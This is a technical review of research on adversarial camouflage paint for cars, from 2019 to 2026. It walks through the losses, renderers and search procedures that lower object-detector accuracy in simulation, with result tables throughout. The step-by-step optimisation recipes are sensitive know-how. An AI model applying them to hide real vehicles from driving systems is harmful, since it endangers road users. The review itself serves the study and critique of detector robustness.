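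| Width of each block | Copies of the pattern | Random mosaic | Mosaic after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 pixels | 1 | 75% | 67% |
| 64 pixels | 4 | 71% | 51% |
| 32 pixels | 16 | 57% | 39% |
| 16 pixels | 64 | 59% | 47% |

The best mosaic lowered the detection rate by 52 percentage points, but a random mosaic with the same layout lowered it by 34. About two thirds of the effect therefore came from simply covering the car in coloured squares. The search may have added less than the remaining 18 points, because it started from the best random mosaics. The 57% detection rate for random mosaics is probably an average, in which case some of them lowered detection further.

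The sharp edges of the squares seem to help reduce detection. When Wu and colleagues stretched random patterns over the texture and blended the colours smoothly, the detector still found the car in 88% of views. They suggest that blurred colours look more like ordinary car paint. Their only plain control was black, so the study does not show how much detection varies among ordinary colours.

These results show that a repeated mosaic can lower detection from many sides, including at distances not used in the search. They are less informative about a car in traffic, because every test view was from within the braking distance at 30 mph.

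The average also weights all viewing directions equally, while the camera of a car approaching from behind records mainly the rear. A detection rate of 39% could mean that the detector misses the car in some frames from every side, or that it nearly always misses the rear and usually detects the sides. The second case would be much more dangerous for following traffic.

Both attacks were limited to coarse patterns. The same tile covered the door, roof and bonnet, even if a different pattern would have worked better on each, and the large blocks ruled out fine detail. Giving each panel its own pattern would have meant searching over many more colours by trial and error, which is slow. From 2021, researchers avoided this limit by using renderers that do supply a gradient. Neither group had painted a real car, so it was unclear how well the patterns would work outside the simulator.

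### Neighbouring cars and shared test scenes

Hu and colleagues used a similar simulation to ask whether paint on one car could hide the unpainted cars around it. This is plausible because a detector also uses an object's surroundings. They replaced the clone with an evolution strategy, which makes random variants of the current pattern and estimates the gradient from their scores:

gradient ≈ (1 / nσ²) · Σ s_k · (c_k − c)

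Here c is the current pattern, c_k is one of n random variants, σ is the typical size of the random changes and s_k is based on the variant's detection score. The scores are measured relative to the average, so the pattern moves away from variants that score above average and towards those that score below it.

The learned pattern had very little effect on the detection of neighbouring cars in these tests, which is mildly reassuring for driving systems. At 18 locations that the search had not used, YOLOv3 drew a box with an IoU above 0.5 in 63.2% of pictures when the central car had an ordinary colour, 61.8% when it had a random pattern and 60.5% when it had the learned one. With 20 camera views per location, the difference between the random and learned patterns is about five pictures in 360. The differences for Mask R-CNN and a third detector, FCOS, were about as small.

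These studies are hard to compare because each used its own cars, scenes and measures. Even detection rates with similar names differ, since Wu and colleagues' P0.5 requires a score of at least 0.5, while Hu and colleagues' P@0.5 requires an IoU above 0.5.

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, tried to solve this problem with AttackScenes, a shared set of ten indoor and ten outdoor virtual scenes. Each scene has 18 cameras and three levels of light, which gives 1,080 combinations for every pattern. The group included dim light because earlier studies had usually tested in bright conditions. Their own attack mainly targeted the detection of people, using patterns for clothing and masks that they computed with full access to Faster R-CNN. They avoided the problem of the missing gradient by bending and resizing flat patterns on photographs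 instead of rendering a solid object. Wu and colleagues adopted the group's score threshold of 0.5 but tested in CARLA, so the two studies still share no scenes.

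## 2021–2023: optimising the whole surface of a car through a renderer

The simulator studies of 2019 and 2020 searched for textures by trial and error because their game engine provided no gradient. From 2021, several groups used differentiable renderers, which provide one, and could adjust every colour on a car at once. In their own simulations, the new textures lowered detection much more than the earlier mosaics had. But the results depend heavily on how accurately the renderer models light, and one of the best-known textures lost most of its effect in a more realistic simulator.

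### A renderer that provides the gradient

The method came from research on the shapes of objects. *MeshAdv* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2018) mainly deformed 3D models of objects such as aeroplanes and bicycles so that networks would misclassify them, but it also changed the models' colours in the same way. It used the Neural Mesh Renderer, a program that draws a mesh from a chosen viewpoint and passes gradients back from the picture to the mesh. Shape is harder to optimise than colour, because a pixel's colour jumps when the edge of a triangle moves across it, and the program has to approximate the gradient there. If the shape stays fixed, a small change in the texture causes a small, predictable change in the picture.

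With one fixed camera and light, changing only the texture produced the intended wrong class in at least 98.6% of attempts. Attacks that had to work from many views succeeded less often. In a test with deformed shapes, an attack computed from five views spread over 60° succeeded in 28% of new views from the same range, and one computed from 15 views succeeded in 48%. Xiao and colleagues also attacked the detector YOLOv3. In a simulated room, they altered the surface of a toy rabbit on a table so that YOLOv3 no longer detected the table.

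A renderer that provides this gradient has to simplify materials and light. When the group re-rendered their deformed objects with Mitsuba, a slow but realistic renderer, the classifiers still made a mistake in about 60% of cases but rarely chose the intended class. The same problem later affected vehicle textures.

### The general objective

The vehicle studies look for a texture T that minimises an expression of this form:

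E_c[ L( D( m_c · R(M, T; c) + (1 − m_c) · B_c ) ) ] + μ · S(T) + ν · P(T)

- M is the car's mesh and T is the texture image that covers it.
- c is one camera position and direction, and E_c is the average over many of them, as in EOT.
- R(M, T; c) is the renderer's picture of the textured car from c.
- B_c is a background picture taken from the same position. The mask m_c is 1 for pixels that belong to the car and 0 elsewhere, so the sum pastes the car into the background.
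- D is the detector, and the loss L is a number that is high when D finds the car.
- S(T) measures roughness, P(T) measures how far the colours are from printable ones, and the weights μ and ν set how much each counts.

The usual roughness term adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

S(T) = Σ (T_i,j − T_i+1,j)² + (T_i,j − T_i,j+1)²

Penalising roughness discourages fine speckle, which a distant camera would blur away. The printability term is the average distance between each pixel's colour and the nearest colour on a list of printable ones. Individual methods omit or change some of these terms. Some, for example, measure roughness on the rendered picture instead of the texture.

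### One step of the search

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *FCA*, short for Full-coverage Camouflage Attack, used 12,500 pictures of a car in the CARLA simulator, each with its recorded camera position. One step of their search works as follows:

1. Take a small batch of the pictures and use a separate network to outline the car in each one. The outline gives the mask.
2. Render the textured car from the same camera positions and paste it over the original car.
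3. Run the detector on the new pictures and compute the loss.
4. Pass the gradient back through the detector, the pasting and the renderer to the texture.
5. Change every colour in the texture slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

For example, a texture pixel on the rear door might have a red value of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first view, it fills two screen pixels, and shade halves its brightness. The loss has a gradient of 0.03 with respect to the red value of one screen pixel and 0.01 for the other, so the texture pixel's gradient is 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.02. The gradient is −0.005 in a second view and zero in a third, where the door is out of sight. The average over the three views is 0.005. Because this is positive, more red would make the car easier to detect, so the program reduces the red value. With the group's settings, the first step would lower it by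 about 0.01, to 0.39.

The same calculation gives the gradients for all the other colours in the texture, so a step with 16 views needs only 16 pictures and one backward pass for each.

### Choosing what to suppress

Researchers disagreed about what the loss should measure. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, wanted textures that transfer between networks. They found that different networks rely on similar regions of a picture to recognise the same object, and reasoned that a texture that disrupts these regions for one network should also affect others. They computed an attention map, which shows how much each part of the picture contributes to the score for "car", and minimised

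(1/K) · Σ G_k / (N − N_k)

Here K is the number of separate hot regions in the map, G_k is the sum of the attention values in region k, N_k is the number of pixels in that region, and N is the number of pixels in the whole map. Suppose a map of 10,000 pixels has one hot region of 2,000 pixels with an average value of 0.8. The loss is 1,600 / 8,000 = 0.2. If the texture splits this region into two regions of 500 pixels each, with an average value of 0.4, the loss falls to about 0.02.

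FCA targets the detector's output directly. YOLOv3 gives each box a class probability and an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains an object. The FCA loss is a weighted sum of the objectness score, the probability of "car" and the IoU between the predicted and true boxes.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues tested these parts separately on four detectors that they had not used in the search. They counted a success when a detector found the plain car but missed or misclassified the textured one. Objectness alone was weakest, succeeding in 43% to 62% of cases. Box overlap alone worked best against YOLOv5, at 91%, but reached only 55% to 56% against the two-stage detectors Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. The full loss succeeded in 88% of cases against YOLOv5 and 72% to 78% against the others. A loss term that works very well on a detector similar to the attacked one may therefore transfer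 badly to other designs.

Duan, Chen and colleagues, in *Learning Coated Adversarial Camouflages for Object Detectors* (2022), aimed for a particular wrong class, "person". They attacked Faster R-CNN and, as *ShapeShifter* had done, held its proposed regions fixed in each step of the search. They used the 300 highest-ranked regions and minimised

(1/n) · Σ −log p_i(person)

where n is the number of regions and p_i(person) is the probability of "person" in region i. The regions overlap the car in slightly different ways, so the texture has to work for many crops of the same picture. Using more regions gave stronger textures over the range they tried, from 50 to 300. They then photographed each car 400 times in a virtual city, half of them in dim light. Simple textures, including random noise, hardly changed the detectors' precision, while the optimised one lowered it considerably. Most attacks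 worked better in dim light.

Duan and colleagues argue that labelling a vehicle as a person or a stop sign is more dangerous than labelling it as a cake. That depends on how the self-driving car responds. Its planner may give a parked van labelled "person" extra room, but the label could do more harm on a moving vehicle if the planner predicts that the vehicle will travel at walking speed.

### What full coverage adds

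The texture from the attention method covered only the roof, bonnet and doors. To separate the effect of coverage from that of the loss, Wang, Jiang and colleagues also computed a version that covered the whole body except the glass, tyres and lights. They tested it on 3,000 simulated pictures from the attention study. The table gives the share of pictures in which each detector correctly found the car with an IoU of at least 0.5. SSD is another one-stage detector.

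| Detector | Plain car | Attention method, part of body | Attention method, whole body | FCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 92.1% | 72.6% | 60.5% | 32.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 86.0% | 62.1% | 51.4% | 34.0% |
| SSD | 81.5% | 65.8% | 49.9% | 28.7% |
| Mask R-CNN | 89.2% | 70.2% | 52.1% | 30.8% |

Covering the whole body lowered detection by another 11 to 18 percentage points. Switching to FCA lowered it by a further 17 to 28 points, so coverage explains less than half of FCA's advantage.

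Covering the whole car helps mainly because some of the pattern always faces the camera. A flat patch seen from 60° to the side appears half as wide, and when it is hidden, changing it cannot lower the loss. With full coverage, each panel can also have a pattern suited to the directions it is seen from, unlike in the earlier repeated mosaics.

Many patches are also optimised only on flat pictures. Duan and colleagues point out that this optimisation shifts and resizes the pattern but never turns it with the object, so the patch is not optimised to work from other viewpoints.

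The pictures in this test do not match a driver's view very well. The camera positions ranged from 22.5° above horizontal to directly overhead. If the distances of 5 to 20 are in metres, as is usual in CARLA, a camera at the lowest angle and 20 m away was over 7 m above the car. The views are like those from a lamp post or a drone, and they show much more of the roof and bonnet than a driver following the car would see. The comparison also lacks a car painted in random colours, so it doesn't show how much of the drop any loud paint would cause.

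### Distance, direction and partial occlusion

In another test of FCA, Wang, Jiang and colleagues rendered the car from every side at six distances and six camera elevations from 0° to 50°, producing 4,320 pictures. They divided the pictures by distance and direction into groups of 90 and ran YOLOv5 on them. The attack's success rate was 93% to 100% at distances of 1.5 and 3, fell to between 69% and 92% at 10, and returned to 100% in seven of eight directions at 20. They do not state the unit of distance.

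The success rate is probably higher at longer distances because it counts only cars that the detector finds in plain paint, not because the texture works better from further away. At a distance of 15, one group has a rate of 80.85%. With at most 90 cars, only 38 out of 47 gives this figure, so YOLOv5 had missed 43 of the 90 plain cars. The rates at 20 may therefore depend on very few cars. The group also used plain backgrounds for this test, which removed the road and other surroundings that normally help a detector.

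To test occlusion, they hid part of the car in another 1,080 pictures. The table gives the success rate by how much of the body was hidden.

| Share of body hidden | Distance 1.5 | Distance 3 | Distance 5 | Distance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 63% |
| 30% to 70% | 98% | 92% | 79% | 77% |
| 70% or more | 96% | 98% | 73% | 79% |

At a distance of 5, hiding a small part of the body lowered the success rate to 62%, from at least 84% in every direction without occlusion. Hiding more of the car raised it again. The increase probably has more to do with the detector than the texture, since a mostly hidden car is hard to recognise in any paint and a small disturbance may be enough to make the detector miss it. The top row matters most for a driving system, because the detector would normally find a lightly hidden car.

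### Learning the simulator's shading

A car rendered separately and pasted into a scene looks wrong in several ways. In the renderer used for the attention method, for example, the windscreen is opaque and the car casts no proper shadow. In *DTA* (Differentiable Transformation Attack), Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2022) tried to combine CARLA's more realistic pictures with a usable gradient. They trained a neural network to predict how CARLA would draw the same car in different paint.

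For the training data, they placed a Toyota Camry at 75 locations and photographed it from eight directions in 50 plain colours. The network receives a picture of the car in one reference colour and works out how light affects each part of it. A later version by the same group reduces this to one multiplication and one addition per pixel:

pixel = A · paint + B

On a shaded door, A might be 0.4 and B 0.05, so paint with a brightness of 0.8 appears as 0.37. A reflection of the sky makes B larger and hides more of the paint. On a tyre, A is zero, so the texture has no effect. The formula is simple, so its gradient is easy to compute. But each pixel depends only on the paint at that point, so the network cannot reproduce the tint a red door casts on the panel next to it.

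The DTA texture is a tile of 16 × 16 colours that repeats over the whole car. The search minimises −log(1 − s), where s is the highest "car" score among the detector's boxes. Suryanto and colleagues tested the texture in four simulated towns, from 5, 10 and 15 m away and at elevations of 0°, 15° and 30°. They compared it with a random mosaic and with CAMOU and the trial-and-error search, both of which they rebuilt in CARLA.

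Against the EfficientDet-D0 detector, AP@0.5 was 0.98 for a plain car, 0.62 for a random mosaic, 0.46 for the older trial-and-error search and 0.34 for DTA. The random mosaic alone therefore produced more than half of the drop in AP that DTA achieved. Against YOLOv4, AP@0.5 was 0.89 for the random mosaic, 0.77 for the trial-and-error search and 0.76 for DTA, so access to the gradient made almost no difference.

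The pattern also transferred to a different car, an Audi TT, and to three detectors that the group had not attacked. On SSD, for example, AP was 0.85 for plain paint, 0.52 for the random mosaic and 0.18 for DTA. The group also tested patches from two earlier methods, including the attention method, by pasting them onto the bonnet, doors, roof and rear. These patches lowered AP less than the random mosaic did on every detector. They were computed under other conditions, which puts them at a disadvantage, but the result suggests that covering the car can matter more than computing the pattern carefully.

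### One pattern for many vehicles

DTA avoids UV maps, which differ from one car model to another, by projecting its tile onto the picture as if the car were mostly flat. This distorts the pattern on curved panels. In *ACTIVE*, Suryanto replaced this projection with triplanar mapping, a computer graphics technique that projects the tile from the side, from the front and from above. Each point takes its colour from the projection it faces most directly, so a door uses the one from the side and a roof uses the one from above.

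A point's position within the tile depends only on its coordinates. If the tile is 0.5 m wide, a point on a door 1.30 m along the car and 0.70 m above the ground takes the colour 0.30 m across and 0.20 m up the tile. The rule works for any shape, so the program could optimise one tile of 64 × 64 colours on five cars at once.

ACTIVE also uses a different loss. DTA lowers only the "car" score, so the detector may still draw a box and label the object as something else. ACTIVE takes every box that overlaps the car with an IoU above 0.5, multiplies its objectness by its score for each class, and minimises −log(1 − s), where s is the highest result. If the "car" score is 0.1 but the same box scores 0.8 for "truck", DTA's loss is 0.11 while ACTIVE's is 1.61, so its search continues. ACTIVE also varies brightness, contrast and size at random during the search.

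Suryanto tested how much each change contributed. Adding triplanar mapping and the random variations while keeping DTA's loss lowered YOLOv3's AP from 0.60 to 0.25. Switching to the new loss then lowered it only to 0.22. But AP for cars is a poor measure of the new loss, because it counts a car labelled "truck" and a car with no box at all as the same failure, even though these are very different outcomes for a planner.

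### The same textures in more realistic light

A texture may work in the images used to compute it but fail in more realistic ones. To measure this, Suryanto took four textures computed for an Audi e-tron and rendered the entire car in Unreal Engine 4, with full lighting and reflections. The table gives YOLOv3's AP@0.5, which was almost 1.00 for a car in ordinary paint.

| Texture | In the pictures used for the search | In Unreal Engine 4 |
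|---|---|---|
| Attention method | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| FCA | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| DTA | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| ACTIVE | 0.01 | 0.07 |

FCA lost most of its effect. In a test with more camera positions, it scored 0.77, while a random mosaic scored 0.70 (lower is better for the attacker). Suryanto attributes this to reflections on the car's metallic paint, which hid much of the pattern and could not be reproduced by the FCA renderer.

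This comparison calls for caution because the developers of a competing method ran it in the same engine they had used for their own search. A matt wrap would also reflect less light than the simulated metal, and a mismatched UV map, the problem that *ALLUDE* found with this same car, could make FCA look weaker than it is. Still, the rise in AP from 0.52 to 0.92 means FCA lost more than 80% of its effect, and DTA's texture also became much weaker even though its search had accounted for shading. A success rate from the attacker's own renderer is therefore poor evidence of how a texture would perform elsewhere.

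### Unseen vehicles and detectors

Suryanto then tested ACTIVE on five cars that had not been used in the search, in 14,400 pictures taken from all sides, at distances of 5 to 15 m and elevations of up to 45°. Of the detectors tested, only YOLOv3 had been used in the search. Deformable DETR and the Pyramid Vision Transformer (PVT) use transformers, a newer type of network that some researchers had thought more resistant to such attacks. The controls were a random mosaic and a simple camouflage pattern that had not been optimised against a detector. The table gives AP@0.5.

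| Detector | Plain | Random mosaic | Simple camouflage | DTA | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| YOLOv7 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Dynamic R-CNN | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Deformable DETR | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| PVT | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

ACTIVE had the strongest effect on every detector, and Deformable DETR was vulnerable despite being a transformer. But the simple camouflage alone accounts for 40% to 57% of ACTIVE's effect, depending on the detector. The detectors are therefore weak partly because they have difficulty with unusual paint in general, and they could have the same difficulty with a car whose paint was not designed to fool them.

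The pattern also affected segmentation networks, which label every pixel in a picture instead of drawing boxes. Some driving systems use them to find the drivable road. One such network, trained on street scenes, correctly labelled 91% of the pixels on plain cars, 50% on cars in simple camouflage and 17% on cars with the ACTIVE texture. In some pictures it labelled the car as road, so a planner that used this output would have apparently free space where the car was.

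### What it costs in appearance

All these textures are easy for people to notice. Suryanto and colleagues did not try to make DTA's bright mosaic look natural. ACTIVE's larger tile and roughness term produce smoother shapes, which its developers compare to graffiti, though they admit the texture is still abstract.

Wang, Liu and colleagues made the most direct attempt to solve this problem. They painted an ordinary picture, such as a smiling face, on the car and penalised changes to it, especially along its outlines. In a survey of 106 people, their texture scored 60% for naturalness, compared with 40% for CAMOU. When they increased the penalty, the texture matched the original picture almost exactly and the attack stopped working.

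Making a texture smoother weakens the attack only slightly. In FCA, the roughness term reduced the success rate by at most 1.4 percentage points. Restricting the texture's colours has a larger effect. ACTIVE has an optional term that adapts the printability idea, but takes its list of colours from the most common ones in the background. With only the roughness term, YOLOv3's AP was 0.20. Adding the colour term made the car less garish but weakened the attack, raising AP to 0.28.

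## 2024–2026: textures that survive changes of light, weather and detector

By 2023, full-coverage textures could hide a simulated car from most sides, but often only in the light and scenery used to compute them. Later groups traced the failures to four causes. Renderers simplified light and weather, scenes came from a simulator instead of photographs, gradients from different views conflicted, and optimizing for average performance could leave the car detectable in some conditions. The newer methods address these problems and, in their developers' own tests, lowered the accuracy of common detectors much more than FCA, DTA or ACTIVE did.

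### Fog on the car as well as behind it

FCA placed its texture accurately but could not reproduce the scene's light. DTA and ACTIVE could, but they projected the tile onto slightly different places during the search and the test. *RAUCA* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) places the texture accurately and also reproduces the light. It renders the car from its mesh and UV map. A neural network then takes a picture of a white car in the same scene and outputs two numbers for each pixel. The rendered colour is multiplied by the first and the second is added, as in DTA's shading formula.

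Fog lowers the contrast of a texture in the camera image. Suppose neighbouring patches have brightness 0.9 and 0.1, and fog multiplies brightness by 0.3 and adds 0.5. The camera then records 0.77 and 0.53, so the contrast falls from 0.8 to 0.24. A search that never applies fog to the car may produce a pattern that needs the full contrast to fool the detector.

Zhou and colleagues computed their texture for an Audi e-tron against YOLOv3 in 16 simulated conditions, which combined four sun heights, from midnight to noon, with four fog densities. They tested it in these conditions and in 16 new ones, using 7,593 images for each set. The table gives AP@0.5.

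| Texture | YOLOv3, same weather | YOLOv3, new weather | Faster R-CNN, new weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| FCA | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| DTA | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| ACTIVE | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| RAUCA | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

The plain car scores higher in the new weather, probably because those conditions were less extreme. RAUCA lowered YOLOv3's AP by a little over half in both sets, so it did not depend on the exact weather used in the search. Random paint accounts for only 14% to 29% of RAUCA's effect in these columns, a smaller share than in most earlier studies. FCA did only slightly better than random paint here and slightly worse in Suryanto's tests, though developers of rival methods made both comparisons.

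Adding weather to the training pictures helped only with the new renderer. With FCA's type of renderer, switching from one weather condition to 16 weakened the attack, raising YOLOv3's AP from 0.60 to 0.64. With the new renderer, the same switch lowered AP from 0.42 to 0.30. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the old renderer put a clear, brightly lit car in front of a foggy background, so the search adapted to unrealistic pictures. The choice of loss mattered much less. Using FCA's or ACTIVE's loss with the new renderer gave an AP of 0.33 or 0.35 instead of 0.30. The group measured only detector output, in simulation and on scale models.

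*TACO* (Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli, 2024) presents a related method for trucks. It renders each scene in Unreal Engine 5, the successor to the engine behind CARLA, with the truck in neutral grey so that a network can take the light and shadow directly from the truck's surface. The attack targets YOLOv8, which has no separate objectness score, so the loss lowers the confidence for all 80 classes in boxes that lie largely on the truck. YOLOv8's AP@0.5 was 0.0099 on images that the search had not used. This near-zero result applies to one truck model and a detector the attacker had full access to, and it is again a measure of detector output.

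### Gradients that leave gaps or cancel out

A rendered image of a car uses only the texture points that correspond to screen pixels, and only those points receive a gradient. Up close, a door might fill 40,000 pixels, so nearly every point on it changes in each optimization step. At four times the distance, the door would fill 2,500 pixels, and most points would not change. Optimizing on distant views therefore changes scattered points, even though a distant camera can see only broad patches.

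*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, from August 2025, fills these gaps by copying gradients from nearby points. Each texture point without a gradient takes the value of the nearest point that has one, if the distance is at most τ. Suppose τ is 1 and only points 2 and 6 in a row of seven have gradients, 0.03 and −0.01 respectively. Points 1 and 3 then get 0.03, points 5 and 7 get −0.01, and point 4 stays at zero because it is two steps from either source. If τ is too large, the attack weakens because the changes spread to parts of the texture that belong to other areas of the car.

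The study's other remedy deals with conflicts between views. Suppose the search is adjusting two colours. In one view the detector still finds the car easily, and the gradient is (4, 0). In another the texture already works well, and the gradient is (−3, 2). The average is (0.5, 1), so the second view almost cancels the change to the first colour that would improve the texture in the first view.

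The program instead sorts the views by loss, starting with the hardest. It leaves the hardest view's gradient unchanged and removes from each later gradient any part that points along or against the earlier ones. Here (−3, 2) becomes (0, 2) and the average becomes (2, 1), so the first colour changes four times as much as before. Removing the overlap also stops similar views from counting repeatedly.

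In the example, the new step resolves the conflict but makes the car slightly easier to detect in the second view. If that view's loss rises far enough, the view moves to the front of the order in a later step.

Filling the gaps helped more than reordering the views. Without either step, AP@0.5 was 0.12 on YOLOv3, the detector used in the search, and 0.41 on Faster R-CNN, which was not used in it. Filling the gaps lowered these figures to 0.03 and 0.18, while sorting the gradients lowered them to 0.09 and 0.32. The two steps together lowered them to 0.02 and 0.15 and added about 23% to the computing time.

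The study's AP results differ from RAUCA's by 13.46 percentage points over distances and 11.03 over angles. These differences are mislabelled in its summary as percentage gains in attack success rate. The averages include many views from high above the car. The next table gives YOLOv3's AP@0.5 at some of the camera elevations and the average over all eight.

| Elevation | Plain | ACTIVE | RAUCA | Gradient calibration |
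|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| 10° | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 30° | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 60° | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of eight | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

All three attacks were weakest at 0° or 5°, the elevations closest to another car's view. The study's explanation is that tyres and other unpainted parts, which are most visible from the side, help the detector. At 60°, YOLOv3 often missed even the plain car. An average over all elevations therefore makes the textures look more effective than they would be in traffic. This study, too, measured only detector output.

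### Rebuilding a car from photographs

Simulators offer a limited set of cars and streets, which never exactly match real ones. PGA, a 2025 attack, instead starts from photographs of the target taken from several sides. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later version of the method, describes PGA as the first physical attack to use Gaussian splatting.

Gaussian splatting represents a scene as a large number of small translucent blobs. Each blob g has a density at point x of

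g(x) = exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the blob's centre, and the matrix Σ sets its size, shape and orientation. Along a direction in which the blob has width σ, the density falls to 61% of its peak at a distance σ from the centre and to 14% at 2σ. Each blob also has a colour and an opacity.

The program estimates a rough cloud of points from the photographs, then adjusts the blobs until pictures of them closely match the photographs. To draw a new view, it flattens the blobs onto the picture and blends them from front to back. If the front blob has a red value of 0.8 and an opacity of 0.6, and a solid blob behind it has a red value of 0.2, the pixel's red value is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. Raising the front blob's red value by 0.1 raises the pixel's by 0.06. This gives the attacker the gradient needed to change the blobs' colours, much as earlier methods changed the colours of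 a texture.

PGA used the standard form of splatting, in which a blob's colour can depend on the viewing direction. This helps to reproduce highlights on real objects, but it also lets the attack make a door orange from the left and green from behind, which ordinary paint cannot do. Lou and colleagues found such inconsistent textures in PGA's output, so an attack that works well while the blobs are being optimised may not survive conversion to a single printed pattern. They report only detector results for PGA.

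### Separating paint from light

R-PGA gives each blob a fixed paint colour, called its albedo, along with its roughness, how metallic it is and the direction its surface faces. The program computes the light L_o leaving a point x towards the camera as

L_o(ω_o, x) = ∫ f_r(ω_i, ω_o, x) · L_i(ω_i, x) · (ω_i · n) dω_i

The integral sums the light from every direction ω_i in front of the surface. L_i is the light arriving from that direction, f_r is the share reflected towards the camera in direction ω_o, and the last factor accounts for the angle between the light and the surface normal n. On a matt surface, the result is roughly the paint colour multiplied by the total light. Paint with a red value of 0.6 gives 0.72 if the light is 1.2 and 0.18 if the light is 0.3.

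The search changes only the albedo, so the same paint has to work in every kind of light. To simulate new lighting, the program replaces the panoramic image of the light around the car. Changing only the albedo also prevents the problem in PGA, because the albedo is the same from every side.

The light in the background must match the light on the car, but Lou and colleagues found that separating paint from light in a whole outdoor scene ruined the reconstruction. They rebuilt only the car with blobs and used an image-translation network to change the light in the background. They trained this network on 21,600 pairs of CARLA pictures, so the method still depends partly on the simulator it was meant to move beyond. For a fair comparison with older methods, they also rebuilt the car from CARLA pictures in the digital tests, so those tests provide little evidence about the benefit of using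 real photographs.

### Why a low average can hide a detection

R-PGA also addresses a weakness of EOT, which optimises an average over views and so can favour a texture that fails badly in one of them. Suppose a detector is tested on ten views of a car. With texture A, its confidence is 0.05 in nine views and 0.95 in the tenth. With texture B, it is 0.30 in all ten. A has the lower average, 0.14, but only B stays below a threshold of 0.5 in every view. If the tenth view is from directly behind, a following car would detect the car with texture A almost every time.

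Lou and colleagues found that three earlier methods tended to fail at the same camera angles, which they attribute to the car's shape and its unpainted parts. Their remedy is to spend more of the search on conditions where the attack keeps failing. The program divides the combinations of angle, distance and light into bins and keeps a difficulty score s for each. After each visit to a bin, it updates the score with the current loss L:

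new s = 0.5 · old s + 0.5 · L

If a bin has a score of 0.4 and the loss is now 0.8, its new score is 0.6. All bins start at 10, so the program visits most of them early. It then picks bin i with probability proportional to exp(s_i / τ), which makes harder conditions come up more often.

The group proves that, if the scores equal the current losses, this amounts to minimising

J = τ · log Σ exp(L_i / τ)

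J lies between the worst loss and the worst loss plus τ · log M, where M is the number of bins. A small τ keeps J close to the worst loss, while with a large τ the search can favour an uneven texture. With τ = 0.1, J is 0.95 for texture A and 0.53 for texture B, so the search would favour B. With τ = 1, J is 2.49 for A and 2.60 for B, so the search would still favour A, even though it would draw the hard view about 21% of the time instead of 10%.

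Lou and colleagues used τ = 1. Their loss sums confidences over a batch of pictures, so the emphasis on hard views may be stronger than in this example. But the proof alone does not rule out a bad view, and most of their results are averages, which could hide one. Their plots, which average over weather, distance and detectors, show a more even loss across camera angles than for the other methods.

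### R-PGA's digital results

The group computed the texture against YOLOv3 and tested it on that detector and five others. For each method, they took 4,320 pictures in CARLA, in six kinds of light and weather, at distances of 5, 10, 15 and 20 m, from 18 directions around the car and at ten elevations between 0° and 90°. The comparison included eight earlier methods, among them GRAC and RAUCA-E2E. GRAC models reflected light and weights some gradients more than others. RAUCA-E2E is a later version of RAUCA that optimises the UV texture directly to reduce sampling errors.

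The table gives AP@0.5. The last column is the mean of the six detectors' values.

| Texture | YOLOv3 | YOLOX | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | Deformable DETR | PVT | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| FCA | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| DTA | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| ACTIVE | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
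| RAUCA | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| GRAC | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Gradient calibration | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| PGA | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| R-PGA | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Lou and colleagues state that R-PGA lowers average AP by a further 6.56% compared with the best earlier method, RAUCA-E2E. This is a difference in percentage points between the printed averages, 0.1333 for RAUCA-E2E and 0.0677 for R-PGA, so R-PGA's average is about half as high. However, the six individual values printed for RAUCA-E2E have a mean of 0.1403, not 0.1333, which would make the gap just over 7 points.

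All three parts of the method helped lower the average AP. It rose to 0.126 without the separation of paint and light, to 0.107 without the relit background, and to 0.097 without the emphasis on hard conditions.

YOLOv3's AP on the plain car was only 0.53, so the test pictures were hard even without an attack. They include darkness, fog and views from straight above, and only a tenth are taken from an elevation of 0°. At a distance of 20 m, a camera at an elevation of 10° is already about 3.5 m above the point it is aimed at. The comparison also lacks a randomly painted car as a control.

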